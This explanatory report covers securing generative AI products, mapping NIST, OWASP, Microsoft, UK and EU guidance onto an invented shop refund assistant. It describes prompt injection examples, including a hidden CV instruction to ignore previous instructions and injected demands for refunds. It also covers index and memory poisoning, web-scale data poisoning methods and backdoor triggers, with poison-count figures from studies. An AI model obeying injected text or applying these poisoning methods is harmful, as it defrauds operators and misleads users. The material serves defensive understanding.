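# Secure development of generative AI products: data poisoning, prompt injection, retrieval and agent actions

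## What is secure development, and what does generative AI change?

Secure development is the practice of building software so that attacks on it fail or do little harm. It consists of secure development tasks, which are defined actions that a team carries out while building a product, such as reviewing a design or checking a data set. Generative AI products, which use a trained model to produce text, images or code, need the same tasks as other software and some new ones, because attackers can also reach them through their training data, prompts, retrieved documents and the tools they call.

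### The secure development life cycle

A software development life cycle is a team's method, written down or not, for designing, creating and maintaining software. Few of the usual methods address security in any detail, according to *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft from NIST, the US standards institute (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). Teams therefore have to add security tasks to every stage, which turns the method into a secure development life cycle. Organisations divide this cycle differently (Microsoft counts five phases, supported by staff training and by monitoring after release), but the work is much the same. An online shop's refund request page can serve as an example.

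The team begins with the requirements that only the buyer can claim a refund and that the refund never exceeds what the buyer paid. Next it draws up a threat model, a written account of what an attacker could want, where they could get in and what would stop them. Here a dishonest customer might try to get the refund on somebody else's order by changing the order number that the browser sends to the shop's server. The path from browser to server crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and the software must check them.

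In the design review, someone who did not create the design checks it against the requirements and the threat model. Programmers then write the code, and colleagues and automated tools check it for mistakes. Testers attack the finished page as the threat model predicts, by entering another customer's order number. The team often releases the product in steps, first to internal test environments and then to more and more users. In the response stage, after release, the team monitors the running product, takes reports of flaws, fixes them and looks for the cause so that the same flaw does not return in the next version.

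In general, the earlier a team deals with a security problem, the less it pays for the same protection, which Booth and colleagues call "shifting left". If the team notices a missing check during design review, someone only has to rewrite a paragraph, but if a fraudster finds it first, the shop pays for both the repair and the refunds. Booth and colleagues use "vulnerability" broadly, to cover unsafe settings, outdated risk analysis and incorrect trust assumptions as well as coding bugs. Trust assumptions matter most for generative AI, because a stranger can steer the product even when all of its code works as the programmers intended.

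### The parts of a generative AI product

A generative AI product is built around a model, which consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. Software appends that token and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. Training adjusts them bit by bit until the model's predictions closely match the desired ones, as Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains.

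Training has two main stages, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Pre-training uses huge amounts of text, much of it scraped from public websites. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions, declines harmful requests or does one job well. The organisation that trains a model is the model producer, a company that builds a product on it is the system producer, and the organisation that buys or uses the product is the acquirer. System producers often do some fine-tuning of their own.

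Ordinary software around the model assembles the text that the model will process for each request. This text usually starts with the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, in plain language, about the product's job and manner. The user's input comes next. Many products add documents found by a search, and some add memory, which consists of notes or parts of conversations that the software saved from earlier sessions. Engineers call all of this text the context.

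The output may be a reply for a person to read, part of a web page, or a command that other software runs without anyone checking it. Tools are the programs a product can call this way, such as a calendar, a database or a payment service.

A retrieval pipeline collects, indexes and searches documents, then inserts the results into a model's input. This technique is also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a product answer from material that was not in the model's training data, such as this week's delivery times. It also lets anyone who can write to those documents put text into the model's input.

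An agent is a product in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The software executes the action named in the model's output, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop continues until the task is done or the software stops it.

### One stream of text, and no code to inspect

An ordinary program keeps the programmer's instructions separate from the customer's data. If a customer types "refund this order twice" into the delivery notes field, the program stores the words and prints them on the parcel label, but it does not act on them, because none of its code treats a delivery note as a command. Programmers sometimes get this separation wrong, but the mistake is then in a specific part of the code, where someone can find and correct it.

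A language model has no such separation. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model products to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The system prompt, a help article and a stranger's email all reach the model as a single sequence, and any part of it can change what the model generates next.

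Products usually label the parts of the input with special markers for the system prompt and the user's turn, and model producers train their models to give the system prompt more weight. This helps, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the input, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail. Nothing in the model's construction prevents it from following a sentence in an email as an instruction.

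Behaviour that comes from training is also hard to look up. A programmer can find the line of code that decides what the refund page does with a negative amount. A model has no such line; its behaviour depends on more weights than anyone could analyse by hand. Google warns that any change to a model can have large and unpredictable effects. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the SSDF to AI, calls model development "still much more of an art than an exact science" and adds that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

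This weakens several stages of the life cycle. Code review covers the software around the model but not the model itself, which determines the answer. A test shows how the model responded to one wording on one run, and the result may differ with another wording or even another run. Version records are also weaker, because the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and developers cannot track everything that went into them as closely as they track source code.

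Flaws in a model also take longer to fix. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code within hours, but a substantial change to a model may need new data and retraining, which Google estimates takes weeks or months, depending on the model's size.

Generative AI also adds entry points to the threat model. In a post on extending its secure development life cycle to AI, Microsoft lists prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and connections to outside services among the places where unsafe input can enter.

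### Data poisoning and prompt injection

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. An attacker may tamper with the data set itself, or with a source such as a public web page before anyone collects data from it. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

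Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. It works through the context of a finished model, so the attacker needs no access to the training data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the product's user and enters the text themselves.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will process for someone else, and may never use the product themselves. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter has made no mistake and has no reason to suspect anything, because the text is hidden. Since the user is the one under attack, the company running the product cannot treat them as the suspect, as it could with direct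 injection.

Practitioners take prompt injection very seriously. In August 2026 OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its list of the ten most critical risks for products built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Recorded incidents are still fairly few, as the headline indicates, so the ranking is probably based more on the harm an injection could do than on recorded losses.

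SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks excessive agency third. This is roughly the danger that a product can do more than its job requires. The list also includes data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical form in which many retrieval pipelines index documents.

### An invented example: the support assistant

Imagine an online shop with a support assistant. Both are invented. The assistant answers customers' emails, searches help articles and earlier emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop obtained the model from a model producer and fine-tuned it on past support tickets, each of which records one customer's problem and what the staff did about it. That makes the shop a system producer. A refund goes like this:

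1. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked, and asks for the money back.
2. The shop's software uses the email to search an index of help articles and earlier customer emails. It picks out the passages that match best, among them the article on damaged goods.
3. The software joins the system prompt, those passages, any notes from the customer's earlier contacts and the new email into one text, and passes it to the model.
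4. The model's output is a request to look up order 4471. The software queries the order database and adds the record to the text: one kettle, 39 euros, delivered on Tuesday.
5. The model runs again on the longer text. This time the output is a request to refund 39 euros, which the software forwards to the payment service, and the money goes out.
6. On the last run the output is a polite reply. The software sends it, closes the ticket and stores the exchange.

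On the old refund page, a few lines of code compared the claim with the order. Now the shop's code contains no rule that a cracked kettle earns a refund, and the outcome depends on how the model interprets text that the customer partly wrote.

The last step also feeds back into the earlier ones. The stored email joins the index, so text from anyone who writes to the shop can turn up in later searches. The closed ticket may also join the data for the next fine-tuning. Booth and colleagues warn that models and the data they interact with can form closed loops of this kind, which attackers can manipulate.

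An attacker can get in at four places. The slowest route is through the tickets used for fine-tuning. An outsider cannot write the staff's side of a ticket, but can choose what to complain about and how to word it. Suppose an attacker submits a series of genuine small complaints, all containing the same odd phrase, and the staff correctly refund every one. A model fine-tuned on those tickets may associate the phrase with a refund, whether or not the next claim has merit. An employee with access to the ticket archive could do the same thing faster by editing it. Both attacks rely on what Vassilev and colleagues call training data control.

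Anyone with an email address can send the shop a message. An attacker can add a paragraph below an ordinary complaint, stating that under the shop's new policy the assistant must refund the order and pay 200 euros in compensation. This is direct prompt injection, and it requires only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send the product some input. An honest customer can also unknowingly introduce an attack by forwarding a courier's email that contains hidden text. That injection is indirect, although it arrives through the same inbox.

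The document index lets an attacker affect other people's conversations. Because the shop indexes customers' emails, a message the attacker sent in March can turn up in June among the search results for a stranger's complaint. It might instruct the assistant to tell customers that they must confirm their card details on a website the attacker runs. The stranger then gets this advice in a reply from the shop's own address. The attacker needs only some control over a resource that the product will retrieve, and anyone who emails the shop has that control.

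Tools bring text into the model's context and let the model act on other systems. The order record in step 4 includes the delivery note that the customer typed at the checkout, so the lookup can carry an injection into the context from a database that the developers trust. According to Google, every connection to another service adds an entry point and raises the possible damage. With the refund tool, the paragraph about 200 euros in compensation can cost the shop 200 euros each time somebody sends it, whereas without the tool it could produce nothing worse than a strange reply.

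## Which tasks do the published frameworks set, and for whom?

NIST's main list of secure development tasks for generative AI is Special Publication 800-218A (Booth et al., July 2024), which adapts the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to AI models. It covers building a product in some detail, but not running it. Microsoft, OWASP, a European standards body and several governments have published guidance that goes further, especially on agents. Nearly all of this guidance is voluntary.

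### How the NIST profile works

NIST lists the SSDF's four groups of practices, each with a two-letter code, on its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*. "Prepare the Organization" (PO) covers people, processes and tools. "Protect the Software" (PS) covers protection against tampering and unauthorised access. "Produce Well-Secured Software" (PW) runs from design to testing, and "Respond to Vulnerabilities" (RV) deals with the flaws that remain after release. Each practice contains one or more numbered tasks. For example, PW.3.1 is the first task of practice 3 in the PW group.

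SP 800-218A is a "community profile", meaning the SSDF's own tasks plus additions for one kind of software. It contains 48 tasks, six of them new. Three of the new tasks involve checking training data, one protecting that data, one protecting model weights, and one monitoring the development environment. For ten tasks, SP 800-218A adds nothing specific to AI. Design review is surprisingly one of these, even though a reviewer who knows only ordinary software may not see why a search index full of customers' emails is dangerous.

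Every task has a priority. High (21 tasks) means critically important for the security of model development compared with other tasks, medium (22) means the task directly supports that security, and low (five) means it is useful but generally no more important than most others. Organisations can set their own priorities, using these as a starting point.

Most tasks also carry numbered remarks of three kinds. A recommendation (R) is something the organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should consider doing, and a note (N) only gives information. PW.1.1.C2, for example, is the second consideration under task PW.1.1. The distinction matters to buyers because a supplier can truthfully report that it follows every recommendation and still have rejected every consideration, including useful ones. Booth and colleagues call the profile a starting point for planning and expect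 organisations to adapt or omit items, including recommendations, according to their risks.

The profile describes what to do and rarely how. NIST was thinking of adding implementation examples in a later version.

### The tasks, applied to the support assistant

PW.1.1, a high-priority task, is threat modelling. Booth and colleagues recommend including threats specific to AI. Their examples are poisoned training data, malicious code or other unwanted content in inputs and outputs, prompts that overload the product, supply chain attacks (tampering with a component made by someone else), leaks of confidential information, theft of weights and badly configured data pipelines. This list covers the shop's poisoned tickets and hostile emails. It covers a message planted in the search index only if the team counts the index as an input, and none of the examples describes a model with authority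 to spend money.

The nearest item is PW.1.1.C2, in which Booth and colleagues suggest checking that no important security decision rests on the model alone, without human review. The assistant fails that check because its output triggers a refund that nobody reviews first. But the shop may decide that a 39-euro refund is not important, and because PW.1.1.C2 is only a consideration, the shop can record the point and carry on.

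Practice PW.3 is entirely new and concerns data. Under PW.3.1 (high), a team analyses data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it to train, test, fine-tune or align a model (train it towards wanted behaviour). The recommendations are to verify the data's integrity and, where known, its provenance (the record of where it came from and what was done to it), and to choose suitable methods such as anomaly detection, filtering or fact-checking. Having a person look through the data is a consideration. Booth and colleagues give no figures for how much poisoning these checks catch.

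Task PW.3.2 (medium) is to track the provenance of all this data and to record which data has no known provenance. According to a note, provenance is not always known. The shop knows the sender and date of every ticket, but this does not help much because the attacker is a real customer with a real order.

PW.3.3 (medium) is to include adversarial samples, which are inputs made to mislead the model, in the training and testing data. The shop might add complaints with an injected demand for compensation, each paired with a reply that ignores the demand. The recommendation to test the samples and control their use is sensible, since a wrongly labelled sample would train the model to grant the compensation.

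PS.1.2 (high) protects the same data from unauthorised access and modification, with continuous monitoring of its integrity. This would stop the employee who edits the ticket archive, or at least leave a trace. It would not stop the outsider whose odd phrase reached the archive through ordinary complaints, because nobody modified anything, so the shop also needs PW.3.1. Booth and colleagues also suggest storing the data for future reference, and note under RV.3.1, the task of finding root causes, that old training data can help a team find out what went wrong. If the shop deletes its tickets after fine-tuning and the model then pays out for an odd phrase, the shop will have no way to trace the cause.

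PS.1.3 (high) calls for protecting weights and configuration settings, as PS.1.2 does for data. Organisations should store weights apart from the training data, monitor them, and restrict access by least privilege, which gives each person or component only the access its task requires. Depending on the risk, further protections can include encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. Under PS.1.1, also high, Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights and raise the possibility of barring all human access.

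PO.5.1 (high) covers separating and protecting the environments for developing, training, building, testing and distributing software. Training pipelines and model registries (catalogues of model versions) should follow least privilege, and sensitive data should stay in approved places. For the shop, this would mean that the fine-tuning job can read tickets but has no connection to the payment service, and that the test version of the assistant uses invented orders. Isolating the running environments from each other is only a consideration. The new PO.5.3 (high) adds continuous monitoring of the development environments, with an alert when model-related activity passes a risk threshold. As worded, it would cover strange activity during fine-tuning but not a strange run of refunds in the live shop.

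The task that comes closest to dealing specifically with prompt injection is PW.5.1 (high), on secure coding. Developers should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and sanitise or drop any that have problems. They should also encode inputs and outputs to prevent unauthorised code from running. Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning to a program with harmless equivalents. For example, if a customer's email contains a script and a member of staff opens the ticket, the browser shows the script as text instead of running it.

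Encoding works because a browser has fixed rules about what counts as code. A plain-English demand for 200 euros in compensation contains no special characters to replace, and to validate it the shop would have to judge its purpose. Outputs are easier to check. A refund request has an order number and an amount, and a few lines of code can compare both with the order database. Booth and colleagues put inputs and outputs in the same recommendation, though the shop can do far more about outputs.

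PW.4.4 (high) also applies to the shop because it did not train its model from scratch. Anyone who acquires a model should verify its integrity, provenance and security, then scan and thoroughly test it before use. PW.7.2 (high) adds scanning all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. A scanner can recognise known malware in a model file, but a backdoor learned from poisoned data is harder to detect because it consists of ordinary-looking weights.

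Under PW.8.1 (high), the organisation includes models in its testing policy. The methods range from unit tests, which check one component at a time, to penetration testing and red teaming, in which people try to break the product as an attacker would. Under PW.8.2 (high), the team tests every model for vulnerabilities, and retests it after retraining or adding new data sources. The shop should therefore retest after each round of fine-tuning and on the day it adds customers' emails to the search index. Every later email also changes what the assistant may retrieve, but the literal wording doesn't require another test because the source is no longer new.

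RV.2.2 (high) covers the response to a flaw. Plans should allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and include criteria for when to stop using it and when to roll back to an earlier version. Booth and colleagues also suggest being ready to switch a model off at any time and continue by other means. The shop, for example, could use a web form that staff process by hand.

A team can roll back a model only if it has kept the earlier version, but PS.3.1, the task of archiving each release, has low priority. A team that works through the list in order of priority would write its rollback plan long before it archived any releases. Restoring the old weights also wouldn't be enough for the assistant, because an attacker's message from March would still be in the index, and the restored model would retrieve it just as the faulty one did.

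### What the profile leaves out

SP 800-218A covers model development: finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. It excludes deployment, operation and most data management. It addresses only cybersecurity and refers readers elsewhere for privacy, bias and intellectual property.

It is hard to separate building a product from running it. RV.1.1 (high) includes a recommendation to log, monitor and analyse all inputs and outputs to detect problems, and for most products that means inputs and outputs from the live product. But none of the 48 tasks is devoted to retrieval or agent actions. For example, none covers how long a customer's email should stay in the index or which refunds a person should approve.

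This was partly because Executive Order 14110 told NIST to produce a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", which are large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The profile keeps the order's focus on models. Booth and colleagues knew of the other risks, since beside PW.1.1 they cite the entries on insecure plugins and excessive agency in OWASP's 2023 list. Readers who follow these references will need that edition, because OWASP has since renumbered its entries. For example, LLM03 meant training data poisoning in 2023 but means supply chain weaknesses in the 2025 list.

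### Microsoft, OWASP and the UK code

Microsoft extended its secure development life cycle to AI in February 2026 and named six areas: threat modelling, observability (being able to see what a running product is doing), protection of memory, agent identity and access control, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Most of these concern a product in use. Agent identity would matter most to the shop. An assistant with its own account can be limited to looking up and refunding one customer's order, whereas one that uses the support manager's login can do everything the manager can.

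Microsoft says it extended its older process because AI products collapse the trust boundaries that process relied on. It also wants training data and weights to have the same protection as source code. In its example, an attacker who poisons a login system to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle can use that picture to open every account. The post names the six areas without setting tasks for them, but Microsoft promised practical guidance on each in the following months.

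OWASP's lists start from the attacks. Each entry in the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* describes a risk, gives examples and suggests ways to prevent it. Prompt injection is LLM01, data and model poisoning LLM04, excessive agency LLM06, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings LLM08. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition. OWASP splits it into three causes, and the assistant could easily have all of them. Its order tool might also be able to cancel orders, which support work does not require. The tool might use a database account that can read every customer's record. The assistant might pay out money without anyone's approval.

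The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, has its own codes. ASI01 is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, and ASI02 is tool misuse. The email that demands 200 euros would be an example of goal hijack leading to tool misuse. ASI03 covers the abuse of identity and privileges. ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning, such as the message that an attacker sends in March and the assistant retrieves in June. Other entries cover groups of agents working together, where a fault in one can spread to the rest.

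These lists are probably the quickest way for a small team to fill the gaps in its threat model. They are less useful for organising the work, because they rank risks without setting out stages, who should act or what record they should keep.

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles that follow a product through design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, including the disposal of data and models. Most provisions assign responsibility to the developer, the system operator who runs the product, or the data custodian who controls the data. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, although the code as a whole is voluntary.

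One provision in the code fills the gap on agents by requiring least privilege for the running product. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators must grant it only the permissions its function requires and assess the risk of granting them. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code first into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles, so a company can cite it in a contract instead of a British policy document.

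### Government guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about agents (*Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, 2026).

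The joint guidance addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), so it covers the stages that SP 800-218A leaves out. The risks it names include weaknesses inherited from language models, a larger attack surface and reduced accountability. In A&O Shearman's summary, the agencies advise building in security controls from the outset and deploying agents in steps, starting with lower-risk tasks. The shop could let the assistant answer questions about delivery times for a few months, then let it prepare refunds for staff to approve, and only later let it pay small refunds without approval. Each step limits the loss while the team learns what customers send.

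A later American document has "super intelligence" in its title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Documents that were already out keep their old wording, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page. The new terms don't indicate how capable a system is.

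NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's controls. Actions directed by an adversary do not count as uninstructed, so an assistant that obeys a fraudster's email has not caused a control incident. Some of the practices would still suit the shop, such as testing the monitoring and strengthening containment before restarting an agent.

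### NIST's unfinished work

Version 1.1 of the SSDF, on which SP 800-218A builds, remains current because Version 1.2 is still a draft. NIST opened *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) for comment on 17 December 2025 and, according to its slides on the update, planned to finish by 31 March 2026. NIST's publication list still showed it as a draft in October 2026, and the entries NIST added up to 19 November include no final version.

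The draft adds two practices for software in general. PO.6 has three tasks on improving a team's security processes over time. PS.4 has four tasks on making updates robust and reliable, preferably with the customer deciding when to install them. That preference would matter a good deal to companies that use a model over the internet. If the model producer replaces the model overnight, the shop's tests from last week will have covered a version of the product that is no longer running.

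NIST's control overlays are at an earlier stage. Special Publication 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for one type of use. NIST plans five overlays, which cover adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. The support assistant fits at least two of these descriptions. So far, NIST has published only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, the use case least relevant to the shop, in January 2026.

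Vassilev and colleagues released the newest draft, Special Publication 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. It continues their catalogue of attacks, whose 2025 edition already covered direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents, according to the OECD's entry on it. The new draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately, according to NIST (2026), which is taking comments until 18 December. As a taxonomy, it sets no tasks for a development team, but people writing a threat model under PW.1.1 can use it to find a common name for each attack and known countermeasures to consider.

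### Threats and frameworks compared

The table shows where a team can look for guidance on each threat. The OWASP codes are from the two 2025 lists. The numbers in the last column refer to the principles of the UK code, and the ETSI standard has the same principles.

| Threat | SP 800-218A | Microsoft | OWASP | UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training or fine-tuning data | PW.3.1 and PS.1.2 (high); PW.3.2 and PW.3.3 (medium) | Threat modelling; same protection as source code | LLM04 | 5 (assets), 7 (supply chain), 8 (documentation) |
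| Altered or stolen weights | PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 (high) | Model publishing; same protection as source code | LLM03, LLM04 | 5 (assets), 6 (infrastructure) |
| Prompt injection | PW.1.1 and PW.5.1 (high) | Threat modelling | LLM01, ASI01 | 3 (threats), 9 (testing) |
| Hostile text in a search index or memory | No task of its own; PW.5.1 if the team treats the text as input | Memory protection | LLM08, ASI06 | 5 (assets) |
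| Harmful actions by an agent | No task of its own; PW.1.1.C2 as a consideration | Agent identity and access control; shutdown | LLM06, ASI02, ASI03 | 2 (design, including permissions), 4 (human responsibility) |
| Attacks that continue after release | RV.1.1 and RV.2.2 (high) | Observability; shutdown | No entry of its own | 11 (updates), 12 (monitoring) |

A filled cell shows only that guidance exists. SP 800-218A has two high-priority tasks against prompt injection, and a team could carry out both faithfully and still lose money to a prompt injection in a single well-written email.

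### Who does which task

Booth and colleagues write for model producers, system producers and acquirers, but do not divide the tasks among them. They expect these parties to share responsibility, and suggest an agreement that specifies who performs each task and how each party will attest, or formally declare, that it has done so. The division below is therefore one reasonable choice for the shop.

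The model producer would check the pre-training data, protect the original weights and test the model before release. It would also publish hashes or digital signatures (PS.2.1, medium) so that customers can confirm they received the file the producer made. Under RV.1.1, it should tell its customers how to report security problems.

As system producer, the shop may have more tasks than it expects. It fine-tunes the model on its ticket archive, so PW.3 and PS.1.2, which cover training data, apply to that archive. If the fine-tuned weights are on the shop's servers, PS.1.3 applies too. The shop also writes the threat model for the whole product, handles inputs and outputs, retests after each change and decides when to switch the assistant off. The model producer cannot do these things for the shop, because only the shop knows that the assistant can reach a payment service.

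The high-priority task PW.4.4 includes a recommendation to verify the provenance of an acquired model and its training data, but the matching item for the producer, PS.3.2.C1, is only to consider disclosing where that data came from. A small shop cannot force the disclosure. It can choose another model or, as PW.3.2 allows, record the provenance as unknown.

If the shop sold its assistant to other retailers, those retailers would be acquirers, whose part is mostly to put security requirements into the purchase contract, ask for evidence and report problems. But a retailer also runs the assistant every day, connects it to its own order database and sets the refund limit. SP 800-218A does not cover operation, but the UK code does, and it assigns much of this work to the system operator. A contract between the shop and a retailer could combine the two documents, using the NIST tasks for building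 the assistant and the UK provisions for running it.

### What is binding

SP 800-218A was never binding on private companies. NIST wrote it under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST did not withdraw the profile, and its project page, updated in April 2026, still lists it as final.

For a few years the SSDF itself had some legal force through federal purchasing. After a 2021 order on cybersecurity, the White House budget office told agencies in September 2022 to use only software whose producers had attested to following NIST's secure development practices. It dropped this requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on risk, and may still ask for the old attestation form. A company that sells an AI product to the US government should therefore check what each contract requires.

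The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but an injected instruction is an attempt to alter a system's outputs. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. In most cases this is the system producer.

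These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Since August 2025, producers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect those models and the computers that hold them.

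David C's example of a model that scores CVs would be high-risk, so from December 2027 its provider will have to deal with instructions hidden in a candidate's CV. An assistant that issues refunds for kettles is almost certainly not high-risk, so Article 15 will not apply to it on either date, but the shop must already protect the personal data in its tickets under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

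## How is training data poisoned, and what can developers do about it?

Experiments since 2025 have measured how much poisoned data it takes to do harm and how much of it the checks catch. SP 800-218A gives no figures for either. A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model during pre-training, and ten to a hundred poisoned examples can change its behaviour during fine-tuning. No available check reliably finds poison in text from the open web, but a team with a small data set of its own has a much better chance of finding it.

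### How a model learns a hidden rule

An attacker who wants to create a backdoor adds documents to the training data in which the same kind of text always follows a chosen trigger. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict that text, so each document strengthens the link between the trigger and the text. A common word would make a poor trigger because it also appears in millions of clean sentences, which would weaken the link. Clean data doesn't weaken the link for a string that nobody else uses, which is probably why small amounts of poison can be effective.

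An attacker who uses a rare string as the trigger must later get it into the model's input, for example by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests file paths containing a particular company's name as triggers. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to insert them.

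Some backdoors have more unusual triggers. The one in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) responds to the length of the input, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning the model activated the backdoor. A buyer who tested such a model on receiving it would find nothing wrong, and would then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

Some poisoning needs no trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) made models mention a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever they wrote a certain kind of text, such as a poem. An attacker can also teach a model false facts.

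### Where attackers get in

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to ensure that planted web content enters a widely used pre-training data set. Many of these data sets are lists of web addresses from which each developer later downloads the content. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on the list and can then change what later developers receive. Frontrunning poisoning exploits sites such as Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its content at known times. The attacker edits pages just before a copy is made, so that moderators have no time to undo the changes.

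Both attacks are cheap. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, reports that about $1,000 buys enough domains to poison many listed data sets effectively, and that $60 is enough for one of them. Frontrunning could reach up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set.

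Developers also crawl the web directly, so an attacker can poison the training data just by publishing a page. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, showed that an attacker could use invisible page code to hide fake medical articles from visitors while a crawler still collected them.

Companies often get fine-tuning data from crowdsourcing or from open-source volunteers, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these contributions are hard to vet. Other companies hire contractors, any of whom could be dishonest. The shop in the running example fine-tunes on support tickets, so any customer can contribute to its training data.

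An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model and offer the model for download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from the older danger of malicious code in the model file, which runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners check only for such code.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so on this assumption they are harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models are harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of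 the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

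The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, but they worked about equally well in both.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this curve to the results:

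ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the size of the data set and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could also fit the data. But they saw the same pattern when they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the data set.

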